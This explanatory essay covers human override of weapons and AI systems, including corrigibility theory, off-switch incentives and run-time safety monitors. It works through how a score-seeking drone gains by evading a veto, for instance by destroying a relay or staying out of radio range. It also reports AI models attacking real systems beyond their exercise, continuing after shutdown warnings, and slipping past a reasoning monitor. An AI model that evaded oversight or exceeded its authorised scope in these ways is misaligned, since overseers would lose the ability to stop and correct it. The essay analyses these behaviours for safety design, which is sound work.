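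Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the shootdown. They also described 15 new training initiatives. The software fixes should reduce false "unknown" labels, but they don't ensure that someone will give a stop order when a label is wrong.

### Giving somebody the job of stopping

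The battle watch captain had the authority to order a stop, and the Navy had several suitable words for that order. But authority alone doesn't ensure that someone will act, because each officer on a busy staff may reasonably assume another is checking the report, particularly if the air-defence commander on the cruiser still appears confident.

The false label also made a stop seem dangerous. If the track had been an anti-ship missile, calling off the attack could have let it hit a carrier with thousands of people on board. Someone had to doubt the label before a stop would seem safe, and another stop button would not have changed that.

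The Navy already has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. It passes on a warning, and somebody still has to turn that warning into an order. A ship could instead have a standing rule:

1. Anyone on the air-defence circuit may call "Bittersweet".
2. The cruiser immediately stops new launches at the suspect track and at other unconfirmed tracks on the route home.
3. A named officer has a fixed time to confirm the stop or lift it.
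4. If the officer doesn't respond, the stop stays in force for those tracks.

This would spare a busy officer the first decision and let the staff stop the next launch before they had found every friendly jet. The call "Stop shooting at us" should have the same effect. A person would understand it, but software programmed to accept only HOLD FIRE or CEASE FIRE would not act on it.

A standing rule also has risks. An anti-ship missile flying at 500 knots covers more than eight nautical miles in a minute, so a mistaken stop could leave too little time to shoot it down. The captain should therefore be able to lift the stop when there is strong evidence that a track is a missile, such as a fast, sea-skimming flight from the Yemeni coast. An "unknown" label caused by an IFF failure would not be enough. An enemy who got onto the radio circuit could also call "Bittersweet" to protect an attack,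 so the rule should apply only to calls on a secure circuit.

Another Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, had shot down the wrong aircraft in July 1988, when it destroyed an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its crew believed they faced an attacking F-14 and reported it as descending, although the ship's data showed it climbing. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser Was In The Middle Of A Refueling Mission* notes that the Gettysburg had far more advanced sensors and networks. The Vincennes crew misread correct data, whereas the Gettysburg crew lacked some of the data they needed because of faulty equipment. Both crews fired on an aircraft they had misidentified, and nobody corrected the error before the launch.

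## The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator, and the theory of off switches

On the USS Gettysburg, officers failed to give a stop order in time. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that attacks its operator.

In his account, the Air Force was training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike, but the drone scored points by destroying sites. It therefore "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, so the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

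None of this happened, even in simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reports Hamilton's correction that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) dates the correction to 2 June but gives no details of who devised the thought experiment.

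The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved. But Hamilton also said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realise the outcome was plausible. That argument is about incentives, and simple arithmetic shows to what extent it is correct.

### Why penalties leave the incentive in place

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike earns 10 points, a vetoed strike earns 0, and the operator vetoes half of all strikes. The drone's expected score per target is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 with the veto and 10 without it. Any way of removing the veto therefore raises the score if it loses the drone fewer than 5 points.

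The difference grows as the operator vetoes more strikes. If the operator vetoes nine strikes in ten, the drone's expected score is 1 point with the veto and still 10 without it. So the incentive to remove the veto is strongest when the drone is choosing bad targets, which is when people most need to stop it.

Now suppose the trainers deduct 100 points for killing the operator.

| What the drone does | Expected score before the penalty | Expected score after it |
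|---|---|---|
| Leaves the veto alone | 5 | 5 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | −90 |
| Destroys the communication tower | 10 | 10 |
| Flies where the radio signal doesn't reach | 10 | 10 |

A second penalty could protect the tower, but the last row would still be worth 10 points. Penalising the drone for striking after a veto would make it obey any veto it receives, but it would still gain 5 points by not receiving one.

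Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue more generally in *Corrigibility* that penalizing one kind of interference gives a capable system a reason to search for kinds the penalty doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build a system that has no reason to interfere.

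The story also depends on the drone being allowed to strike when the operator is silent, as in Sanders's Policy 10, a default that Hamilton didn't mention. If every strike needed the operator's approval, killing the operator would leave nobody to approve the next one. If the trainers gave points only for approved strikes, killing the operator would cut the expected score from 5 to 0.

But that rule gives the drone a different incentive, because it could raise its score from 5 to 10 by getting the operator to approve everything. For example, it could frame each picture so that the school next to the missile site is out of view. As with the hospital ship, the operator would need some information that didn't come from the drone.

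The War Zone asked why the trainers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making it impossible. That is the right question for an ordinary drone, because an engineer could lock the weapons so that they fire only with a coded approval. The lock would work whatever the drone's score, as long as the drone's software couldn't alter it. Soares and colleagues warn that a system smarter than its designers might get around limits that looked solid to them. A drone that can only steer, point a camera and release a missile has far fewer ways around such limits.

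### A less dramatic version

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, was sceptical of the story when he first heard it. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023), he says that reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding it for results, often produces surprises. These usually happen because the software has taken its directions literally or found a loophole in the scoring, and rarely because it has understood its situation and turned on its controller. His example is a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before it would have lost.

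A drone could remove the veto in the same way. Suppose it can approach its targets over open ground, where the radio works and the operator vetoes half the strikes, or from behind a ridge that blocks the signal and makes it miss one target in five. The drone averages 5 points on the open route and 8 on the ridge route, so after enough practice flights it flies behind the ridge. Its software can learn this from a record of which routes have scored well, without representing an operator or a veto.

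Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he didn't think the events could have happened as Hamilton described them, and that the review under Directive 3000.09 would have caught anything like them. He is probably right about an attack on the operator, which testers would notice. They could much more easily overlook a habit of flying behind ridges, because it resembles a sensible tactic for avoiding enemy radar. To detect it, they would have to compare the drone's routes with the veto switched on and off.

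### Paying the drone to accept a veto

If a veto lowers the drone's score, the trainers could compensate by awarding points for obeying it. If the award is 8 points, the drone's expected score with the veto is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9, so it still gains a point by removing the veto. If the award is 12, the expected score is 11, and the drone gains by provoking vetoes, which it could do by turning towards a hospital. Only an award of 10 points removes both incentives.

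A fixed payment would soon be wrong, because the value of carrying on changes during a mission. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed a payment that adjusts itself. He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI would have a reason to seize the detonator unless its expected score was the same whether or not the explosives went off. For the drone, the rule would be:

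score after a veto = points for obeying + (average score expected without a veto − average points expected for obeying)

The part in brackets adds or subtracts points so that the drone's expected score is the same with a veto as without one.

Soares and colleagues tested a version of this against five requirements for a system that accepts correction, which they call "corrigible":

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
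2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't try to cause the press.
4. Any other systems it builds obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it does its job.

Utility indifference meets the first requirement, and the system won't give up any of its ordinary score just to change the chance of a press. But it fails the fourth requirement completely. Suppose a lead drone sets up the software of ten smaller drones, and leaving out their stop-order receivers would save a little battery power. The lead drone's score doesn't depend on whether the receivers work, so it leaves them out to save the power. For the same reason, it has no incentive to repair its own receiver if the repair would lower its score at all.

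Awarding points for a veto also gives the drone an incentive to cause vetoes after bad luck. Suppose clouds hide the target on half of all missions, and the drone scores 0 on a cloudy mission and 10 on a clear one. If it never provokes a veto, its expected score is 5. If it does something alarming whenever it meets cloud, so that the operator vetoes the mission, only clear missions go ahead, and they average 10 points. The drone receives that average for each vetoed mission too, so its expected score doubles to 10. Soares and colleagues give a similar example with a coin toss and a small mechanical arm that presses the button on tails.

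Their paper left the problem unsolved, and later papers have addressed parts of it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can satisfy all five requirements in every setting of a broad class, including ones where the system can tamper with its own reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal to meet every requirement except the fourth, and an extension for the fourth. Neither result is about weapons. For a drone that doesn't build or program other machines, the fourth requirement matters less, and an engineer can enforce the first with a lock.

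### Learning that ignores interruptions

The drone behind the ridge raises the narrower problem of how to keep vetoes during training from teaching it to avoid being vetoed. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in.

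Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and to use a learning method that ignores the change. Q-learning, a common method, already does this because it estimates the value of a situation from the best action available, even if the robot then does something else. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change to Sarsa removes this bias.

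With Q-learning, the drone's estimate of the open route's value would stay close to 10 points no matter how often the operator intervened. The ridge route would be worth 8, so the drone would stay on the open route, where the radio works.

The main limit is that the method assumes the designers have already chosen the right reward. An operator usually vetoes a strike because something is wrong with it, but a drone that excludes vetoes from its learning can't learn the reason. If it scores 10 points for every missile site, including one in a school playground, it will keep proposing the playground, and the operator will have to refuse each time.

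The mathematical guarantee also holds only in the long run, and it requires the drone to disregard some interruptions early on to explore. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the drone would still disregard about 7 percent of button presses after a million steps. That is tolerable in a simulator but not with live missiles, so the drone should finish learning before it carries any. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether every learning method can be adapted, including policy search, a method now in wide use that adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating what each action is worth.

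### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make use of the information in a veto. In their model, a robot is considering an action whose worth to a human is u. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what u is. It has three choices:

- act without asking, which is worth u;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can permit it or switch the robot off.

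Suppose first that the human is a perfect judge and permits the action only when u is above zero. Waiting is then worth E[max(u, 0)], where E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot doesn't wait, it must choose between acting and switching off based on the average alone, so the best it can do is max(E[u], 0). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, so the robot never loses by letting the human control the switch, and it gains whenever u could be either positive or negative.

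For example, suppose a drone has found what looks like a missile launcher. There is a 90 percent chance that it is one, in which case the strike is worth 10, and a 10 percent chance that it is a crane with a family living beside it, in which case the strike is worth −20.

- Acting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- Deferring to a perfect judge: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The drone gains 2 points by asking, because the judge prevents the bad strike. Hamilton's drone had no such incentive. It earned points for every site it destroyed, so a veto could only lower its score.

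### Operators who make mistakes

Real operators are imperfect. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the strike is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

Deferring is better than acting only if 9 − 11e is more than 7, so the operator's error rate, e, must be below 2/11, or about 0.18. An operator with a minute to study the picture might be wrong 5 percent of the time, and deferring would be worth 8.45. With only ten seconds, the same operator might be wrong 25 percent of the time. Deferring would then be worth 6.25, so the drone would do better by bypassing the operator.

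Delay also weakens the drone's incentive to defer. If launchers that escape while the drone waits for an answer reduce its score by 3 points on average, deferring even to a perfect judge is worth only 6. A fast battle weakens the incentive in both ways, because the operator makes more mistakes and each second of waiting loses more points.

The kind of mistake the operator makes matters too. If an operator has stopped checking and approves every strike, as some Patriot crews came close to doing, deferring is worth 7, the same as acting. The drone gains nothing by bypassing this operator, but the operator doesn't prevent any bad strikes either. If an operator stops every bad strike but also refuses 30 percent of the good ones to be safe, deferring is worth 6.3. The drone would then gain by bypassing the operator, even though the operator is the only person protecting the family beside the crane.

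That result depends on the −20. If the commander thinks that killing the family is ten times worse, the bad strike is worth −200, and acting without asking falls to 9 − 20 = −11. The drone's best alternative to asking is then to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Deferring to the cautious operator is still worth 6.3. Deferring to the hurried one, who is wrong 25 percent of the time, is worth 9 − 29 × 0.25 = 1.75, which is also better than switching off. If operators were wrong more than about 31 percent of the time, the drone would hold fire without asking. A heavy enough penalty for a wrong strike therefore changes both the error rate at which the drone stops asking and what it does instead.

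Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose the drone's software puts the chance of a real launcher at 99 percent when it should be 90. On that estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the operator is wrong less than 2 percent of the time. Few operators are that accurate in a hurry. An enemy with a convincing decoy could cause this kind of overconfidence.

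Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes shouldn't defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. They also warn against making a robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be too ineffective to be worth having. In their calculations of human error, they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of error and any beliefs the robot might have. This is useful for weapons, because a tired operator with ten seconds to decide can easily make a mistake when a great deal is at stake.

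The model's main limit, noted in *Corrigibility Transformation*, is that its result applies only to a system that is already trying to serve the human's interests, and building one is a difficult open problem. The model also covers only a single decision, in which the human's choice is the robot's only source of further information. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to a series of decisions in which an AI can act or ask each time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds that a machine may have information its supervisor can't see. A drone directly above a launcher might have a sharp image while the operator has a blurred one, so it would have reason to rate the operator's judgement poorly. But the operator may have learned by telephone that refugees arrived that morning, which the drone can't detect.

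In practice, a weapon's software shouldn't decide whether its operator is worth consulting. A lock that requires human approval works at any error rate. The arithmetic still helps designers, because it shows when a system that can bypass the lock would gain most from doing so.

### Which weapons this applies to

All of these arguments concern systems that choose their actions to raise a score, by learning from past results or planning ahead. Most of the weapons described so far, including CAPTOR, Patriot and Aegis, follow preset rules instead. A broken radio or a missing line of code can keep them from obeying a stop order, but they have no score that improves when the order doesn't arrive. Soares and colleagues make the same point about simple programs, which are easy to switch off.

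A trained neural network isn't enough to create the problem either. The software that guides a drone over the last few hundred metres to a marked truck may have learned to recognise trucks, but it doesn't compare courses of action. The risk begins when software also chooses routes, timing, targets or what to report, and its score depends on strikes that a person could forbid. Freezing the software before deployment prevents it from learning new behaviour but doesn't remove any it learned in training.

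In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that even systems that pursue a score won't necessarily resist shutdown. Staying switched on may help with one goal, but a system can have several, and these may include respecting what people want. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable machine will resist, but it doesn't apply to Hamilton's drone, whose score at first counted only destroyed missile sites.

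### Evidence from current AI models

The clearest recent evidence comes from AI models working on computers, not from weapons. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a setup error had left it available. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

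One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

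Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often in reruns with clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that the systems were real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later decided that the models had also behaved badly. It found that their reasoning was biased towards continuing and that they were willing to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. It found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents therefore support the part of Hamilton's argument about a machine pursuing its task past the limits people had in mind, but not the part about it attacking its supervisor.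 Some leading language models have also carried on with a task after a warning that they were about to be shut down, although Thorstad reports that clearer instructions greatly reduced or ended this.

The incidents also expose a weakness in abort conditions that a system evaluates for itself. Only the model could test the condition "stop if the target is real", and its reasoning favoured the answer that let it continue. A drone with similar software might receive a genuine stop order and conclude that the enemy had faked it. A separate program should check the order's authentication code and cut off the weapons without consulting the software pursuing the target.

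That program shouldn't rely on the weapon's explanations either. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the same behaviour. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

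## Automatic ground collision avoidance as a model for fast overrides

Many F-16 fighters carry a separate program, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that can overrule the pilot. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, flies the aircraft clear and returns control to the pilot. It entered service in 2014.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, called "two recover" over the radio three times, but the student was unconscious and couldn't act on the order. Auto GCAS started a recovery at about the time of the third call, and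 the jet pulled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The last moment for a recovery

The NASA manager of the project, Mark Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out how the system works. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. Predict a recovery. The software calculates where the jet would go if a recovery began now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity and then a climb.
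2. Scan the terrain. It reads the ground ahead from a stored digital map and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a side view of the hills.
3. Compare the two. It adds a safety buffer to the terrain and checks whether the recovery path would cross it.
4. Act if necessary. If the path is clear, the pilot keeps control. If it isn't, the autopilot flies the recovery.
5. Return control as soon as the jet is on course to clear the ground.

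Because the software predicts the recovery rather than the crash, it does not take control of a jet flying toward a mountain as long as a pull-up would still clear the mountain.

Engineers measure the remaining margin in seconds. Zero means that a recovery starting now would just scrape the ground. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less margin than that doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

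A margin in seconds works better than one in feet would. A jet descending at 900 feet per second, roughly the rate of the 2016 dive, loses 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. In a shallow descent at 100 feet per second, it loses only 150 feet in the same time. A fixed threshold of 1,350 feet would interrupt almost all low flying, and one of 150 feet would trigger far too late in the dive.

### Saves and false alarms

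The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Some of these pilots might have pulled up by themselves in the last second, but the unconscious student could not have. The first save interrupted an attack when the system pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive a split second before impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

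The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, counts 34 such accidents, with 24 deaths, between 1992 and 2004. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to Super Hornets, the type of jet that the Gettysburg shot down.

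Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that after the system had saved four pilots, testers were still checking fixes for problems found in the field. The system also depends on its map, so it cannot avoid a new radio mast that isn't on it.

False alarms worried the designers even more. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection. The accidents Fabara counted averaged between two and three a year, so even a low error rate could make most recoveries unnecessary, as with Patriot's missile warnings.

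### Three requirements in order

The designers gave Auto GCAS three main requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Collision avoidance ranks last among the requirements, even though it is the system's purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) also ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues list more specific rules under each main requirement. The table applies some of these rules to cases where the ground is ahead and the requirements could conflict.

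| Situation | Deciding requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A navigation unit has failed, so the software might pull the jet the wrong way | Do no harm | No recovery |
| The jet is taking fuel from a tanker | Do no harm | No recovery |
| The pilot is landing | Do not impede | No recovery |
| The pilot is flying low through a valley with three seconds to spare | Do not impede | Wait |
| The pilot is unconscious in a dive and everything works | Prevent collisions | Recover |

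In a list without priorities, "prevent collisions" and "do not impede the mission" would conflict at every landing, and a programmer would have to guess which one to break. Sanders's ten rules for missile defence had this problem.

But an order of priority isn't enough by itself, because a system that never acted would satisfy the first two requirements and save nobody. Auto GCAS avoids this by limiting both. Skoog's version of "do no harm" requires only "reasonable certainty" that a recovery won't make things worse, and "do not impede" applies only until the time available falls below 1.5 seconds. The designers also accepted some losses. For example, the system doesn't help a pilot who is about to hit a hill while landing, because it can't distinguish that descent from a normal one reliably enough.

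### Overriding the override

The pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery, a rule that comes under "do no harm". The pilot can also start a recovery manually, which helps someone who is disoriented but conscious. Before a low-level flight, the pilot can switch from the normal mode to one with smaller safety buffers and less protection, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

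If the pilot does nothing, the recovery continues. Silence therefore counts as consent, as in Sanders's Policy 10, but here the pilot is consenting to a climb rather than a missile launch. An unnecessary climb usually takes a few seconds and may make the pilot miss an attack run. A disoriented pilot who feels sure the jet is level could also interrupt a recovery they needed.

### The switching rule

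Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple program, the runtime monitor, checks a complex controller while it is working. In the best-known version, the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, the monitor switches between two controllers. The main one performs well, but nobody has verified that it is always safe. The other is a fallback that does much less and is easier to verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older 747. In Auto GCAS, the main controller is the pilot.

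The rule needs two sets of states, where a state is everything relevant about the vehicle at one moment, such as its position and speed. The allowed set, A, contains every state that breaks no constraint. The safe set, S, contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle in A from then on. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in A because it hasn't hit the wall, but it isn't in S because it can no longer stop in time.

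In words, the monitor passes on the main controller's command if the vehicle would still be in the safe set after carrying it out. Otherwise, it uses the fallback immediately. In symbols, if x is the present state and F(x, u) is the state that follows command u:

command = u_main if F(x, u_main) ∈ S, and u_fallback otherwise

The vehicle starts in S, and every command the monitor accepts keeps it there, as does the fallback. So it never leaves S, however badly the main controller performs. Engineers can replace the main controller with a new neural network without repeating the proof.

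For example, suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v² ÷ 2a = 900 ÷ 10 = 90 metres to stop, so a rule that triggered braking only at the boundary would let it overshoot by 90 metres. If a monitor checks every tenth of a second, the drone covers 3 metres between checks. At 95 metres from the boundary, the monitor can let it continue, because it will still have 92 metres at the next check. At 92 metres, the monitor has to brake, because by the next check the drone would have only 89.

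The proof assumes that the sensors are right, the vehicle moves as the model predicts, and the fallback works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the last assumption. Its monitor checks each plan the fallback proposes, and if a new plan is unsafe, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

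Several monitors can still conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a boundary. One design deals with the more urgent danger first, so the aircraft pulls up and crosses the boundary. That is clearly right over a training range, but if the boundary is a national border, a commander might have wanted a turn instead. A single monitor handling both limits could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it would cost much more and take much longer to develop.

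### Aircraft flown by AI

Auto GCAS uses no machine learning. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) nevertheless considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify aircraft flown by neural networks, because engineers cannot yet prove enough about the networks.

The US Air Force tests AI pilots on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. In 2023 the aircraft flew the first dogfight between an AI and a human pilot, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the same aircraft used an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. An intercept brings the jet close to another aircraft but doesn't establish whose it is.

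A second programme that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, was closer to Auto GCAS. Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests of "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that users set. The same programme put another company's AI agent on the jet. These rules are particularly useful with an outside agent because the monitor enforcing them doesn't depend on how the agent works.

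In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 with its core software unchanged. The pilot on board can flip a switch to take back control, but the uncrewed combat aircraft now in development will have no pilot on board. *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Conducts First Autonomous Flight* (Daleo, 2026) reports that one of them, the YFQ-48A, has made its first autonomous flight. The Air Force Safety Center reported in February that the YFQ-48A's programme had begun weapons-integration testing. A person on the ground can use an off switch only while the radio link works, so the onboard monitor will matter more than it does on a crewed F-16.

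### Which stop conditions a monitor can enforce

Hobbs and colleagues express constraints as inequalities on a vehicle's state, such as "distance from the other aircraft minus 30 metres is at least zero". Only some of a commander's stop conditions fit that form easily.

| Stop condition | What the monitor can measure | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside an area or above a height | Position, speed and turning distance | Yes, if navigation is working |
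| No strike after 14:00 | The time, plus the weapon's flight time | Yes |
| Break off after ten seconds without contact | Age of the last valid message | Yes |
| Obey a stop order | A valid code on the order | Yes, while the weapon can still turn away |
| No strike near a hospital | Distance to hospitals on a list | Only for those listed |
| Spare friendly aircraft | An IFF reply | Only if the reply arrives |
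| Spare civilians and people who are surrendering | Nothing directly | No |
| No excessive civilian harm | Nothing directly | No |

The time limit shows why the monitor needs the safe set as well as the allowed set. If a missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target, firing it at 13:59:50 breaks no rule at launch, but it will strike 30 seconds after the 14:00 limit. The monitor has to block launches from 13:59:20 onwards unless the missile can turn away in flight.

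An engineer could make "civilian" look like the other constraints by requiring a classifier to assign at least 95 percent certainty that a person is a combatant. The monitor can check this score because it is a number. But the proof would then show only that the weapon never fires when the score is below 95 percent, and the score can be wrong. The ethical governor had the same weakness.

Research on self-driving cars doesn't solve this problem. *Perception Simplex*, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites, aims to prevent collisions even when the car's main software fails to detect an obstacle. This safeguard is useful for a car because it has to brake whether the obstacle is a pedestrian, a soldier or a concrete block, but a weapon has to distinguish between them.

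The other big difference is whether a safe fallback exists. After a pull-up, an F-16 is usually in empty sky. A drone hunting for trucks has a fallback nearly as good, because it can turn away and keep searching. But suppose a warship detects an unidentified object flying towards it, and its commander wants to guarantee that the ship never shoots down a friendly jet and that no missile ever hits the ship. Firing might break the first guarantee and holding fire might break the second, so neither is a safe fallback. The ship is therefore already outside S, and the proof doesn't apply. Ranking the guarantees would produce a decision, but if protecting friendly jets came first, the ship would hold fire whenever the object might be a friendly jet, even if it was actually a missile.

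Auto GCAS does nothing when a sensor fails, because the pilot can usually still fly the jet. A weapon's monitor should instead block the attack if it can't determine the weapon's position or the time, because it can no longer show that the weapon is within its limits. Jamming makes such failures likely, and a false navigation signal is worse because the monitor may not detect it. Auto GCAS has an easier problem because it guards against terrain, not an enemy trying to deceive it.

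The off switch also needs different treatment, because an operator who turns off a weapon's boundary check risks the lives of people beyond the boundary, while a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly risks their own. Arkin's rule that two people must approve a blocked attack would suit this switch better. False alarms would still be a problem, since a crew whose monitor kept blocking valid shots would soon look for ways around it.

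A monitor can still help with a condition it cannot measure by ensuring that a person judges it as late as possible. Suppose a munition dives at 60 metres per second and needs three seconds to pull out. It must start turning away at least 180 metres from the target, and the monitor can calculate this point much as Auto GCAS calculates the last moment for a pull-up. At that point, the monitor could turn the munition away unless an operator watching the video had sent or renewed permission within the previous two seconds. The monitor would check only the age of the permission, leaving the operator to judge whether the truck's crew were surrendering. If the crew raised their hands when the munition was 150 metres away, it would still hit them because it could no longer pull out in time.

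## Orders signed in advance and orders that run as code

A monitor that diverts a munition unless an operator renews permission needs a working communications link. When there is no link, or no time to use it, the commander must make the judgement beforehand. Three recent proposals try to make this possible. One uses a signed directive, another uses an order that the machine interprets, and the third uses rules that run as code on the weapon.

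### The advance control directive

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive", which would record what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, which records the treatments a patient would want or refuse if they later became unable to decide. Devitt has in mind swarms too large for one person to follow, cyber defences too fast for anyone to follow, and robot submarines too slow to hold anyone's attention.

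The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a fast system and speed up a slow one, so that the commander could judge each decision at a human pace. The directive would then contain:

1. a description of the system, including its sensors, range and weaknesses;
2. the conditions it is meant for, such as terrain and weather;
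3. the types of mission it may carry out, and their limits;
4. the legal obligations and other rules that apply;
5. the commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction;
6. lines of responsibility, separating functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised;
7. safety procedures;
8. plans for managing and retrieving a damaged vehicle;
9. the records the system must keep for review afterwards.

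A commanding officer signs the directive before the operation and must know the system intimately. More senior commanders need only a summary of the main decision points, but Devitt suggests they should accept ultimate responsibility for using the system.

It is less clear when the directive lapses. The directive covers a "specified temporal period" without contact, but none of the nine items is an expiry time or a way to withdraw it. Suppose it covers 12 hours and the link returns after two. The commander presumably takes over again, but the planners should write this down, along with what happens if the link drops again.

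Devitt argues only that any justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, not that such weapons are justified. Her less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. Australia, her case study, has not committed to the idea of such directives.

### Meaningful human command

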